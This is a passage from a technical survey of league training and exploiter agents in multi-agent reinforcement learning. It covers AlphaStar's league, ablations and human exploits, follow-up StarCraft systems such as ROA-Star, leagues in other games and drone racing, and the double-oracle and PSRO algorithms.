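A sampling rule can only choose opponents that are in the pool. In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game from the first section, suppose the pool contains only always-rock and always-paper. The policy with the best worst case against this pool plays paper 3/4 of the time and scissors 1/4. It wins an average of 1/4 per game against either opponent, so no reweighting of the pool would reveal a problem. But an opponent who always plays scissors wins an average of 3/4 per game against this policy. The policy is therefore more than twice as exploitable as one that plays each move a third of the time.

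Leenders and colleagues argue that training against a diverse population makes robustness "a property of the training distribution". Their comparison agent, an ordinary network trained against scripted programs and a PFSP pool, won all 100 test games against the second-strongest program in their ranking, which was among its training opponents. It won 1% of its games against the strongest program, which it hadn't trained against. This doesn't establish a blind spot, because the strongest program may be the better player and the result comes from a single training run. The agent also won at least 96% of its games against four weaker programs that it hadn't trained against.

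The ring attack on KataGo is probably a clearer case, because reweighting its old networks would have given KataGo little practice in the positions the attack depends on.

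## AlphaStar's league of main agents and exploiters

A program learns to counter only the strategies its training opponents use. AlphaStar's developers therefore trained extra agents, called exploiters, to find weaknesses in the main agents they meant to use. They added saved copies of the exploiters to the pool of training opponents and called the whole population the league.

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, spends them on buildings and an army, and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. They see only the areas around their own units and buildings, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is preparing. A game lasts about ten minutes, and AlphaStar has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step.

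Whether an early attack or patient growth works better in the game depends on what the opponent does. The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision* gives an example in which a soldier and a worker each cost 50 units of money, but the worker then earns 40 more every minute. An early attack, called a rush, can beat an opponent who has bought only workers, but if the opponent has prepared for it, the rush fails and leaves the attacker poorer. Strategies can therefore beat one another in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors.

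### Learning from human games

Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network for each race to predict what human players did next, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting imitation policies already played better than about 84% of people on the game's official server.

During this training, the network also received a summary of the human player's strategy. The summary listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made and everything that appeared later in the game. A single network could therefore play many strategies, depending on the summary.

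All the agents in the league started as copies of these imitation policies and then improved by reinforcement learning. Vinyals and colleagues didn't want them to drop most of the human strategies during training. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose more games when it first tries flying units, so reinforcement learning would discourage flying units before the agent had learned to use them. To prevent this, they penalised agents for choosing actions with different probabilities from the imitation policy. In some games, the main agents also earned a reward for following a strategy summary taken from a human game.

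### Twelve learners in three roles

The league trained 12 agents at once. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Only the main agents would eventually play against people. The roles differed in their opponents, in when the system saved a frozen copy of each agent, and in how often it reset the agent to the imitation policy.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
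|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP over all saved players, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, with easier past versions while the exploiter is struggling | PFSP over all saved players |
| Copy saved | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
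| Reset | Never | After every save | After a save, with 25% probability |

Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took roughly 11 hours. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. A central coordinator kept estimates of how often each player beat every other player and used these estimates to choose opponents.

A main agent played its self-play games against the current main agents of all three races. It played the 15% share against saved main agents that it could no longer beat and against past main exploiters. An open-source reimplementation, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, has the same saving and reset rules and shows one way to choose opponents for these games. It first looks for saved main exploiters that still beat the main agent by a wide margin. If it finds none, it looks for older main agents that the current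 one no longer beats reliably. If it finds none of those either, it uses the games for self-play.

Main exploiters played only against main agents, past or present. After a reset, a main exploiter returned to the level of the imitation policy and would lose almost every game to a main agent that had trained for weeks. While its chance of winning was below 20%, it therefore played half its games against older main agents, using the PFSP weighting that favours evenly matched opponents. This served the same purpose as the curriculum in the attack on KataGo. The main exploiter's task was harder than the KataGo attacker's in one respect, because the main agents kept learning and an exploit could stop working before the exploiter had mastered it.

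League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat, which Vinyals and colleagues call global blind spots. For example, if every saved player defended poorly against flying units, a league exploiter could beat them all with an air force. A main exploiter might find the same weakness, but it could also win with a trick that worked only against the current main agents.

### Why the league resets exploiters and tolerates weak ones

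Once the league has saved an exploiter, the main agents can train against the copy, so the original is no longer needed for that exploit. With further training, the original would probably refine the same strategy. Resetting it to the imitation policy restores the wide range of human strategies, and the next run may find a different weakness. Vinyals and colleagues give diversity as the reason for the resets and observed that exploiters quickly tried different combinations of units while main agents did not. They don't explain why league exploiters reset less often. A likely reason is that beating the whole league takes longer than beating three agents.

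Training did not push main exploiters to become good all-round players, because they weren't rewarded for beating other exploiters and no agent was training specifically to beat them. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October announcement of the final version, compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by trying to expose the player's flaws. These friends don't need to be able to beat everyone else.

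A risky rush, for example, suits an exploiter better than a main agent. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of an earlier version, reports that very quick rushes were popular at first in that version's league and disappeared as training progressed. A main agent that always rushed would lose to any prepared opponent, but a rushing exploiter is useful in training because it beats main agents that fail to scout or defend in time.

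The league also saves exploiters that run out of time before reaching a 70% win rate. They do little harm, because PFSP gives the main agents few games against opponents they already beat.

### From an exploit to a fix

Players often protect their base with a wall of buildings, leaving a narrow gap for their own units. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* describes a match in which AlphaStar closed such a gap with a single unit. Vinyals told the reporter that AlphaStar had learned this through reinforcement learning and "especially" from the exploiters, since an exploiter would probably slip through an imperfect wall.

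The league's rules suggest how this would have happened. Suppose a main agent leaves the gap open. A main exploiter sends units through it in some games and wins those games more often, so reinforcement learning makes the attack more common. The main agent doesn't learn from these games, because it trains only on games the coordinator sets up for it against other main agents and saved players. It starts to learn a defence once the league saves a copy of the exploiter, which can take up to 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours.

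The main agent then meets the exploiter often. Suppose it wins 20% of its games against the exploiter and 90% against each of 200 other saved players. With the squared weighting that DI-engine uses, the exploiter has a weight of 0.64 and each of the others has 0.01. The exploiter's share of the PFSP games is

0.64 / (0.64 + 200 × 0.01) ≈ 24%

PFSP makes up half of the main agent's games, so this is about 12% of all its games. Uniform sampling would have given the exploiter 0.25%. The exploiter also gets some of the 15% share for past exploiters, because it still beats the main agent so often.

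These losses put strong pressure on the main agent to fix the weakness. Once it wins 90% of its games against the saved copy of the exploiter too, it faces that copy no more often than any other saved player. If the weakness later returns, the main agent's estimated win rate against the copy falls and the two play more often again. Meanwhile, the original exploiter has restarted from the imitation policy and is training to exploit a different weakness.

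This account of the wall comes from Vinyals's explanation in the interview, which gives no win rates from before and after the fix. Human players also plug gaps in walls, so AlphaStar may have learned the move from their games and then learned to use it reliably by training against the exploiters.

### Leaving out the exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of exploiters by training leagues without some roles. They used the cut-down setup from the forgetting experiment, with one map, only Protoss players and training limited to 10 billion steps. A learner in the full league would have processed about 19 times as many steps in 44 days.

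| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both types of exploiter made the main agents stronger. The Elo ratings come from games against a fixed set of test agents, about a third of which were 20 early league exploiters from the full league. Main agents that had trained with league exploiters may have had an advantage because they had practised against similar opponents. The experiment also didn't test league exploiters without main exploiters, so it can't show whether league exploiters alone would have been enough.

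Relative population performance is a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues that compares two leagues. Imagine that each league sends one of its agents to play a game, without knowing which agent the other league will send. Choosing an agent is itself a zero-sum game, so it has a Nash equilibrium. If A and B are the leagues, the measure is A's average win rate when both choose according to the equilibrium:

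RPP(A, B) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i · P_ij · q_j

Here P_ij is the probability that agent i from league A beats agent j from league B, and p_i and q_j are the equilibrium probabilities of sending those agents. A value of 50% means the leagues are evenly matched. A league with one strong agent can do badly if the other league has a good counter to that agent, so a league scores better when its agents cover for each other's weaknesses.

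Vinyals and colleagues give a single percentage for each league but don't say which league it played against. If all three played the same opponent, the increase from 6% to 62% is large, but the percentages are still hard to interpret in absolute terms.

They describe the measure as one of exploitability, but it covers only opponents already in one of the two leagues. In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game from the first section, suppose league A contains always-rock and always-paper, while league B contains only always-rock. Always-paper wins every game against league B, so league A's relative population performance is 100%. Yet always-paper is just as exploitable as always-rock, because it loses every game to always-scissors, which is in neither league.

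The score also measures the whole league, including the exploiters. Adding exploiters could raise it because they beat agents in the other league, even if the main agents kept their weaknesses. Only a main agent would play against people, and the ablation did not include training new exploiters against the finished main agents.

### How much the human games contributed

A separate set of runs varied the use of human data in the same simplified version of the game. None of these runs had exploiters, so the last row of this table describes the same league as the first row of the previous table.

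| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| With human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar did worse than the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent, which had a rating of 418 on the same scale. Reinforcement learning improved the imitation policy by only 84 points when nothing kept it close to human play. The penalty for departing from human play added another 380 points, and the strategy summaries added 140 more.

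The full use of human data therefore added almost 1,400 points, compared with 284 for the two types of exploiter. The two figures don't divide the credit exactly, because each component's effect may depend on which others are present. No run used exploiters without human data. DeepMind argued in its October announcement that such a league would have had almost no chance of discovering successful strategies in a game this complex.

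Human data and exploiters partly address the same problem. According to the announcement, reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on strategies that are easy to improve and abandon the rest. The penalty keeps the abandoned strategies in an agent's own repertoire, and exploiters use them against it. The comparison with main agents alone shows that exploiters helped even when training already used human data.

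The human data also affected which exploits the league could find. Every exploiter started from the imitation policy, so it was most likely to discover attacks that resembled human play, which was useful preparation for games against people. An attack as unusual as the one on KataGo would probably have been harder to find, because the exploiters would have had to move far from the imitation policy.

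### Evidence from the full league

The main exploiters became less successful as the full league trained, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The comparison over time is reasonably fair because the exploiters always restarted from the same policy and had the same time limit. It shows that exploits became harder to find within that limit. But the main agents were also getting better in general, so the exploiters, like the chess exploiters described earlier, may have won too rarely to discover a specific weakness.

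The researchers also tested the main agents against 17 strategies from outside the league. They had trained the validation agents without exploiters and made each one follow a hand-picked strategy. One used a cannon rush, which means building armed towers near the opponent's base early in the game, and another built flying units early. The main agents did better against these opponents as training went on. (The caption of the figure describes a rising share of validation agents beating the main agents, but this is presumably a slip, since the text reports the opposite.)

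The league hadn't trained against the validation agents, so the improvement can't come from memorising how they play. The improvement is good evidence that the main agents could handle a broader range of strategies. It doesn't measure their worst case, because nobody had trained the validation agents to find weaknesses in the finished main agents.

Vinyals and colleagues also checked for cycling. At each stage of training, they calculated the equilibrium mixture over all the players saved so far, and the mixture gave most of its weight to recent players. One player entered the mixture on day 20 and stayed for five days before newer players displaced it entirely. If the league had been cycling, older players would have kept returning to the mixture.

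They then counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, meaning groups of three players in which each beats the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The larger number of exploiters explains only a small part of the difference. Main agents were a quarter of the learners. If they were also a quarter of the roughly 900 saved players, then about 1 in 40 groups of three with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with about 1 in 9,000 groups of only main agents.

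The exploiters therefore specialised as intended, with strategies that beat some players and lost to others. Newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters, so the main line of training had largely avoided the cycling described in the first section. Both this count and the equilibrium mixture cover only players from the league, so neither could reveal a weakness that all of its exploiters had missed.

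### Games against people

In 2019 AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the official StarCraft II server, where the matchmaking system chose its opponents. The final version was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings put it in Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked it above 99.8% of ranked players. It won 61 of 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

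These games show that AlphaStar was strong against typical opponents at that level, but Vinyals and colleagues state that they "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". AlphaStar used anonymous accounts so that its opponents would play normally. This made the rating more reliable, but it also prevented people from studying AlphaStar and planning against it. During an earlier round of testing, some players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games and worked out that they belonged to AlphaStar. DeepMind stopped that round and later switched between accounts to avoid recognition.

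The best-documented case of a person exploiting AlphaStar is from January 2019, when the professional player Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, beat a prototype in a live match. The Escapist describes how Komincz flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base while its large army was advancing on his. AlphaStar brought the whole army home to deal with them. Komincz flew the units away as soon as the army arrived, waited for it to leave, and attacked again. AlphaStar responded the same way each time, which gave him time to build an army that could win.

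Several simple responses would have worked, such as leaving a few units at home. This failure isn't evidence against the final league, though, because the prototype came from the earlier league, which didn't yet have the fixed exploiter roles. The prototype had also trained for only seven days, and it was the first version to play in public with a camera that, like a human player's, showed only part of the map at a time.

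*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) considers three explanations for the loss: difficulty with the camera, too little training, and weaknesses that earlier versions also had. Korzekwa thought the first two mattered more. Earlier agents with about as much training as the prototype had lost 94% of their league games against the agents that beat Komincz 5–0 in December. But he couldn't rule out that those stronger agents had the same weakness, since it was unclear whether any training opponent had used this kind of attack.

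Korzekwa also looked at games from the summer of 2019 that players had shared because they suspected their opponent was AlphaStar. In some, it trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into a dangerous bottleneck, or kept using a strategy that was failing. He wrote before DeepMind published its results, and the games may have come from versions with less training than the final one.

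Other reports of weaknesses are less detailed. Professional player Raza Sekha described a game that AlphaStar lost to an unusual army of only flying units. In DeepMind's October announcement, Komincz said he could still see some of AlphaStar's weaknesses but didn't name them. In a forum thread to which franzji (2019) contributed, another player who had watched the published games claimed that AlphaStar would walk into the same trap repeatedly. This resembles what happened in Komincz's match, but it is one person's impression, and the post doesn't identify a specific trap.

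According to the same thread, AlphaStar beat Serral, one of the world's best players, 4–1 at the BlizzCon convention in November 2019. Serral reportedly couldn't use his own equipment or set up his usual keyboard shortcuts, a serious handicap in a game that depends on speed. Five games under those conditions are weak evidence of how AlphaStar would do against a top player who had time to prepare.

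David Churchill, a computer scientist who reviewed the AlphaStar paper, thought the system was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*, he added that some people could probably still beat it, especially since it had to train on every new map, while human players adapt much more quickly.

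## Leagues after AlphaStar: better-directed and cheaper exploiters

AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often as training went on, perhaps because they kept restarting from the imitation policy and learned only from wins and losses, which left them too far behind the main agents. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argue in *TStarBot-X* that these exploiters rarely caught up late in training and that their computation should have been used elsewhere.

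### A smaller copy of the league

Han and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league for games between two Zerg players on a single map. Their system generated game data about 73 times more slowly than AlphaStar's. In several runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two simple early attacks, and the rest of the league also built only a few kinds of units.

The resets were part of the problem. Giving each exploiter as many training steps as in AlphaStar's league would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, which never reset, and they fell further behind as training went on. They also started from an imitation policy weaker than AlphaStar's.

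Han and colleagues therefore gave the exploiters better starting points. They fine-tuned copies of the imitation policy on six subsets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, such as an early attack with workers. An exploiter that starts from one of these copies can already play the strategy and only has to learn to beat the main agent with it.

Exploiters can also continue training from earlier exploiters. Before each training period, the system picks the saved exploiter whose win rate against the current main agent is closest to 50%, considering only those that win between 20% and 50% of their games and that no later exploiter has continued. If there is none, the new exploiter starts from the initial policy. In the paper's example, the second exploiter continues the first and wins more than half its games, so the third starts from the initial policy. Meanwhile, the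 main agent practises against the saved second exploiter, whose win rate falls to 48%. The fourth exploiter then continues the second, because 48% is closer to 50% than the third's 40%.

A simpler rule always continues training the exploiter with the highest win rate. In trials with short training periods, it filled the league with strong versions of similar attacks and made the main agent's training less stable.

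Two other changes had little to do with exploiters. Six hand-written rules taught the main agent basic responses, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing an enemy flyer. During the first four minutes of a game, a new penalty kept an agent's play close to that of its version from about 12 hours earlier. Unlike the fixed imitation policy, this reference improves as the agent does.

Han and colleagues used relative population performance to compare these changes with their copy of AlphaStar's league in week-long test runs. The new exploiters alone clearly improved the main agents' score but raised the whole league's score only slightly. The rules added a little and the new penalty added much more, so better exploiters account for only part of the final agent's strength.

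The full run lasted 57 days, and its main agents won 35 of 36 games against players in StarCraft's Master and Grandmaster leagues. The agents had an advantage because they didn't have to move a camera around the map. No Grandmaster played more than seven games, which left little time to look for a weakness. The Grandmaster who won a game said the agent was bad at multitasking.

### Giving each exploiter a strategy

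In 2023, another Tencent team found the same decline in its own copy of AlphaStar's league. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues suggest that a restarted exploiter has too many possible strategies to search freely. Their system, ROA-Star, assigns most exploiters a strategy to follow.

The strategies are summaries of human games, like those AlphaStar's main agents sometimes followed. Huang and colleagues grouped the summaries from about 121,000 games by similarity and sampled equally from each group to get 193 summaries. The main agent trains with randomly chosen summaries, and for each one the system keeps running averages of the agent's win rate and of how far its build order departs from the summary. The second average is included because a low win rate may only mean that the agent can't carry out the strategy.

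At each reset, an exploiter gets one of three set-ups:

| | Ordinary | Exploitative | Explorative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Starting policy | Imitation policy | Current main agent | Imitation policy |
| Assigned strategy | None | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most often | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately |

An exploitative exploiter starts at the main agent's level and refines the details of a strategy that already works, which may expose weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units. An explorative exploiter looks for weaknesses in overall strategy by trying something the main agent can't yet do. Both kinds keep the same strategy until the next reset instead of switching every game.

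AlphaStar rewarded agents for following a summary based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the target. Suppose the target is gateway, cybernetics core, stargate, stalker, stalker, where the stargate is the building that produces flying units. An agent that skips the stargate is only one change from the target, so it gets most of the reward without learning to build the stargate, which is the important part.

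Explorative exploiters instead earn a reward for each correct item up to the first mistake, which gives the agent in the example credit for only two items. Training also makes the missed item more likely by minimising

L = −Σ_i e_i · log π(a_i | o, z)

Here π(a_i | o, z) is the probability that the exploiter chooses action a_i, given its observations o and the strategy summary z. The marker e_i is 1 for the action that builds the missed item and 0 for every other action. The loss applies only to decisions about what to build, so it doesn't interfere with learning to fight.

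Huang and colleagues tested the new method on six build orders that the main agent rarely followed correctly. After 400 million steps with AlphaStar's reward, exploiters never built the last item correctly. With the new method, they did so in 50% to 80% of the cases where every earlier item was right.

### Predicting what the opponent is hiding

Huang and colleagues also examined AlphaStar's published games against people and report that it rarely scouted well and that Grandmasters beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. AlphaStar's developers had used a cannon-rushing agent as a validation opponent, but improving against that agent evidently didn't prepare AlphaStar for human cannon rushes.

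ROA-Star therefore includes a network that predicts the opponent's strategy. An encoder compresses the enemy units and buildings seen so far into a short list of numbers, h. From h, a decoder predicts how many units of each type the opponent has, which technologies it is researching and where its important buildings are. The two learn from human games by minimising

L = −E[log p(y | h)] + β · KL(q(h | o) ‖ N(0, 1))

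The first term penalises wrong predictions of the true strategy y. The second, weighted by β, keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a standard normal distribution. The encoder then stays fixed during league training, and every agent receives h as an extra input.

The predictions also provide a reward for scouting. Let H(t) be the prediction error at time t, measured by cross-entropy. Every 30 seconds, the agent earns

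r = max(H(t) − min H(t′), 0)

where the minimum is over the following 30 seconds. The agent loses nothing if the error rises, since predictions naturally get harder as a game goes on. Computing the reward requires the opponent's true strategy, which is available only in training.

Agents trained for five days with opponent modelling, including the scouting reward, won 52% of games against an opponent that relied on stalkers, compared with 22% for agents without it. Against three other fixed strategies, the gains were 6 to 10 percentage points.

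### Tests against other agents and professionals

Huang and colleagues compared five versions of the league after five days of training. The table shows each main agent's lowest win rate against any main agent saved during the five runs. The values come from the published chart and are matched to the versions in the order that fits the text.

| League | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar's league | 6% |
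| With randomly chosen strategies for exploiters | 12% |
| With opponent modelling | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| With these exploiters and opponent modelling (ROA-Star) | 50% |

Choosing strategies based on the main agent's record worked better than choosing them at random, and combining the new exploiters with opponent modelling helped far more than either alone. After ten days in a longer comparison, ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any agent from either league was 44%, while the AlphaStar copy's was 1%. Their average win rates were much closer, at 84% and 70%.

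These worst cases measure general strength as well as robustness. The copy's worst opponent may have been a strong ROA-Star agent that would have beaten it without any special trick. The copy also used much less computation than the original AlphaStar, and Han and colleagues had already found that AlphaStar's method works badly at small scale. The 1% is therefore weak evidence of how the original would have done.

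The games against people are better evidence because the players had time to adapt. Three professionals each played 20 games against the version trained for 50 days, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays during breaks, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Two of the three chose a fee that depended on their results. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one player and drew 10–10 with each of the other two. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, who ranked second in the world among Protoss players. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1.

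Huang and colleagues conclude that none of the three professionals found a strategy that consistently beat ROA-Star. But ROA-Star led all three series early on, so the two players who tied must have won more than half of their later games. ROA-Star might have lost a longer series.

### Rewarding moves that worry the target

Assigned strategies narrow an exploiter's search, but most of the reward still depends on who wins. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, add feedback after every move by using the target's own estimate of how well it is doing. The lower that estimate, the better for the exploiter, whose reward for action a in state s is

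r(s, a) = R(s, a) − α · γ · (1 − d) · max_b Q(s′, b)

R is the game's ordinary reward and s′ is the state that follows. Q(s′, b) is the target's estimate of its future reward if it plays b, and the maximum assumes it plays the action with the highest estimate. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and d is 1 if the game has ended and 0 otherwise. The weight α controls how much the target's estimate counts.

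Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and α is 0.01. If the target's expected outcome after a move is 0.8, the exploiter gets an extra reward of about −0.008. If it is 0.2, the extra reward is about −0.002. The exploiter therefore learns to prefer the second move before it has won a game. Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant so that the extra reward is never positive, because the exploiter might otherwise prolong the game to collect more of it.

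This method requires access to the target's value estimates as well as its moves. A league's developers have this access for all their agents, but an outside attacker may not. The estimates can also be wrong, because the target learned them against other opponents. For example, KataGo's estimates would hardly have helped an exploiter find the ring attack, because they didn't reflect the danger until too late. The method is probably most useful for finding weaknesses that the target's estimates partly reflect.

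Bairamian and colleagues measured savings in training time rather than in games, because computing the estimates takes extra work:

- In tic-tac-toe, against a perfect player, the exploiter learned much faster than one rewarded only for results.
- In Connect 4, against a player that looked three moves ahead, it was again much faster. A version that relied on the opponent's evaluation alone failed to learn, with an average score of about −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1.
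- In the Atari game Boxing, it beat the results-only version but learned more slowly than an exploiter rewarded for every punch it landed.
- In *For Honor*, a commercial combat game from Ubisoft, a league with the new exploiters produced 16 that reached an 85% win rate in about 100 hours. A league with results-only exploiters produced 13.

The *For Honor* league trained one main agent and one main exploiter at a time, without human data, on two graphics processors. Bairamian and colleagues also tried rewarding exploiters for landing hits or for avoiding them. The new method produced 11 successful exploiters in every 24-hour run, while these two alternatives produced at most nine.

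They then played the best main agent from each type of league against the others, with 1,000 duels per pair. The agent trained against the new exploiters won 80% of its duels against the main agent from the results-only league and at least 66% against the other two. But producing more exploiters didn't always help. Exploiters rewarded for avoiding hits succeeded more often than results-only exploiters, yet the main agent trained against them lost 67% of its duels against the main agent from the results-only league.

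### Leagues outside StarCraft

Some systems called leagues train exploiters, while others only keep a pool of old or fixed opponents. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a league with exploiters for simulated eleven-a-side football. The league follows AlphaStar's design, with one main agent and one main exploiter, but leaves out league exploiters to save computation.

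In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) train racing drones in a league without exploiters. The learner's opponents are its own past versions 75% of the time, with recent ones more likely. Otherwise they come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these learned to fly alone as fast as possible and ignore other drones. The other 16 are saved versions of four drones that learned by racing one another.

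In simulated four-drone races against a mixture of opponents, drones trained only against their own past completed about 80% of the race on average, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. Adding the fixed pool to training raised the completion rate and cut the lap time to 4.96 seconds. Some of the test opponents came from the same training methods as the fixed pool, so the league drones may have benefited from having trained against similar opponents. But they also crashed less often in races among more than four copies of themselves, a larger field than any in training. With eight drones, they completed 56% of the race on average.

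The league policy also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, it finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. When he raced three autonomous drones at once, they completed 92% on average and he completed 58%. He often took risks to catch up, but he was trying to win rather than make the other drones crash. An exploiter trained to block or confuse the drones might reveal weaknesses that ordinary racing doesn't.

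The drone-chase study by Gavin and Bronz also uses a pool of past opponents and has no separate exploiters. Its results show that training against a single fixed opponent can prepare an agent badly. Pursuers trained only against a scripted evader caught it in 65% of episodes, but they caught the evader trained with PFSP in only 3.5% and crashed in 84%. Because both sides keep learning, the evader partly acts as an exploiter, but it is never trained afresh against the finished pursuers.

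None of the StarCraft, *For Honor* or drone studies froze its finished agent and trained a new exploiter against it. Most of the gains they report are in win rates or completion rates against existing opponents, and the fighting-game study by McDonald and colleagues found that such results are a poor guide to exploitability. ROA-Star's games against professionals come closest to a direct test, though 20 games give a person far less practice than an exploiter gets. A fairer way to compare ROA-Star with the AlphaStar copy would be to freeze both main agents after ten days and train the same kinds of exploiters against each, with equal computation.

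## Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

League training depends on many hand-made choices, such as how many exploiters to train, whom they play and when they reset. An older method replaces most of these choices with a calculation. It calculates the best mixture of the policies found so far, then finds a policy that beats this mixture. The new policy is an exploiter that targets the whole mixture instead of a single agent.

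*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced this method as the double-oracle algorithm and used it to plan a robot's route past hidden cameras. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response to a given opponent, and the algorithm uses one for each player.

### The double-oracle algorithm

Each player starts with a population of one arbitrary policy. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

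1. Solve the restricted game, in which each player may use only the policies in that player's population. This gives an equilibrium mixture σ₁ for player 1 and σ₂ for player 2.
2. Find player 1's best response to σ₂ and player 2's best response to σ₁, searching all the policies in the full game.
3. If both best responses are already in the populations, stop. Otherwise, add them and start the next round.

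A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, and every round except the last adds at least one of them, so the algorithm must stop. When it stops, player 1's population already contains a best response to σ₂. Because σ₁ and σ₂ are in equilibrium in the restricted game, σ₁ earns at least as much against σ₂ as any policy in that population, so σ₁ is also a best response to σ₂ in the full game. The same argument applies to σ₂, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

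The best responses also show how far an unfinished run is from equilibrium. Player 1's best response to σ₂ earns at least the value of the game, because player 2 can't hold player 1 below that value. Against player 2's best response, σ₁ earns at most the value. The value lies between these two payoffs, and the gap between them is NashConv, the summed measure from the first section. McMahan and colleagues stop the algorithm once the gap is small enough.

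The table shows a run on the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, with both players starting from always-rock.

| Round | Population | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 |

Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium in round 2 doesn't use rock. Exploitability stays at 1 until scissors enters the population, then drops to zero. Unlike iterated best response, the algorithm keeps its earlier policies, so it doesn't cycle back to rock.

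The equilibrium of this game uses every move, so the algorithm had to find them all. It saves work only when a few policies are enough to form an equilibrium. In one of McMahan and colleagues' robot problems, the adversary could place a camera in 32 ways, but in the equilibrium it chose one of four placements with 99% probability. In another, with 328 possible placements, the algorithm finished in 47 rounds, so the adversary's population contained at most 48 of them.

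### Learning the best responses

McMahan and colleagues could find the robot's best route with a standard shortest-path algorithm, but no such method exists for a game like StarCraft II. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses (*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). They called the resulting method policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

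PSRO starts with a policy that moves at random. In each round, it trains a new network for each player against frozen policies from the other player's population, which is the same one-player learning problem that an exploiter faces. It then plays the new policies against the old ones and records the average results in a payoff table. If each player has k policies, adding one on each side creates 2k + 1 new pairings. Finally, a meta-strategy solver turns the table into a probability mixture over each population. These mixtures, the meta-strategies, determine how often the next networks meet each opponent.

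Several older methods differ from double oracle only in this mixture. Lanctot and colleagues write the mixture as a list of probabilities, one for each of the K saved policies, from oldest to newest, and a last one for the policy still being trained.

| Method | Opponents of the new policy | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Its own current version | (0, …, 0, 0, 1) |
| Iterated best response | The newest saved policy | (0, …, 0, 1, 0) |
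| Fictitious play | All saved policies equally | (1/K, …, 1/K, 1/K, 0) |
| Double oracle | The equilibrium of the payoff table | (σ₁, …, σ_K, 0) |

In the weighted game, double oracle finds scissors as soon as it has rock and paper, because it responds to paper alone. Fictitious play responds to an even mix of the two. Rock beats scissors so heavily that the best response to this mix is a second copy of paper. In the run described in the first section, fictitious play added four copies of paper before it switched to scissors.

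A new network that trains only against the equilibrium mixture never faces the policies outside it, so it may play badly against them or in positions that the equilibrium never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1). In Leduc poker, a γ of 0.4 led to the lowest exploitability, while 0.1 was best for beating weak opponents.

The solver that worked best in their poker tests was a version of the replicator dynamics, which come from models of evolution. If x and y are the two players' mixtures and A is the payoff table, the share of policy k changes at the rate

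dx_k/dt = x_k · [(Ay)_k − xᵀAy]

The term in brackets is policy k's payoff minus the payoff of the whole mixture. The shares of policies with above-average payoffs therefore grow, and the other shares shrink towards the minimum.

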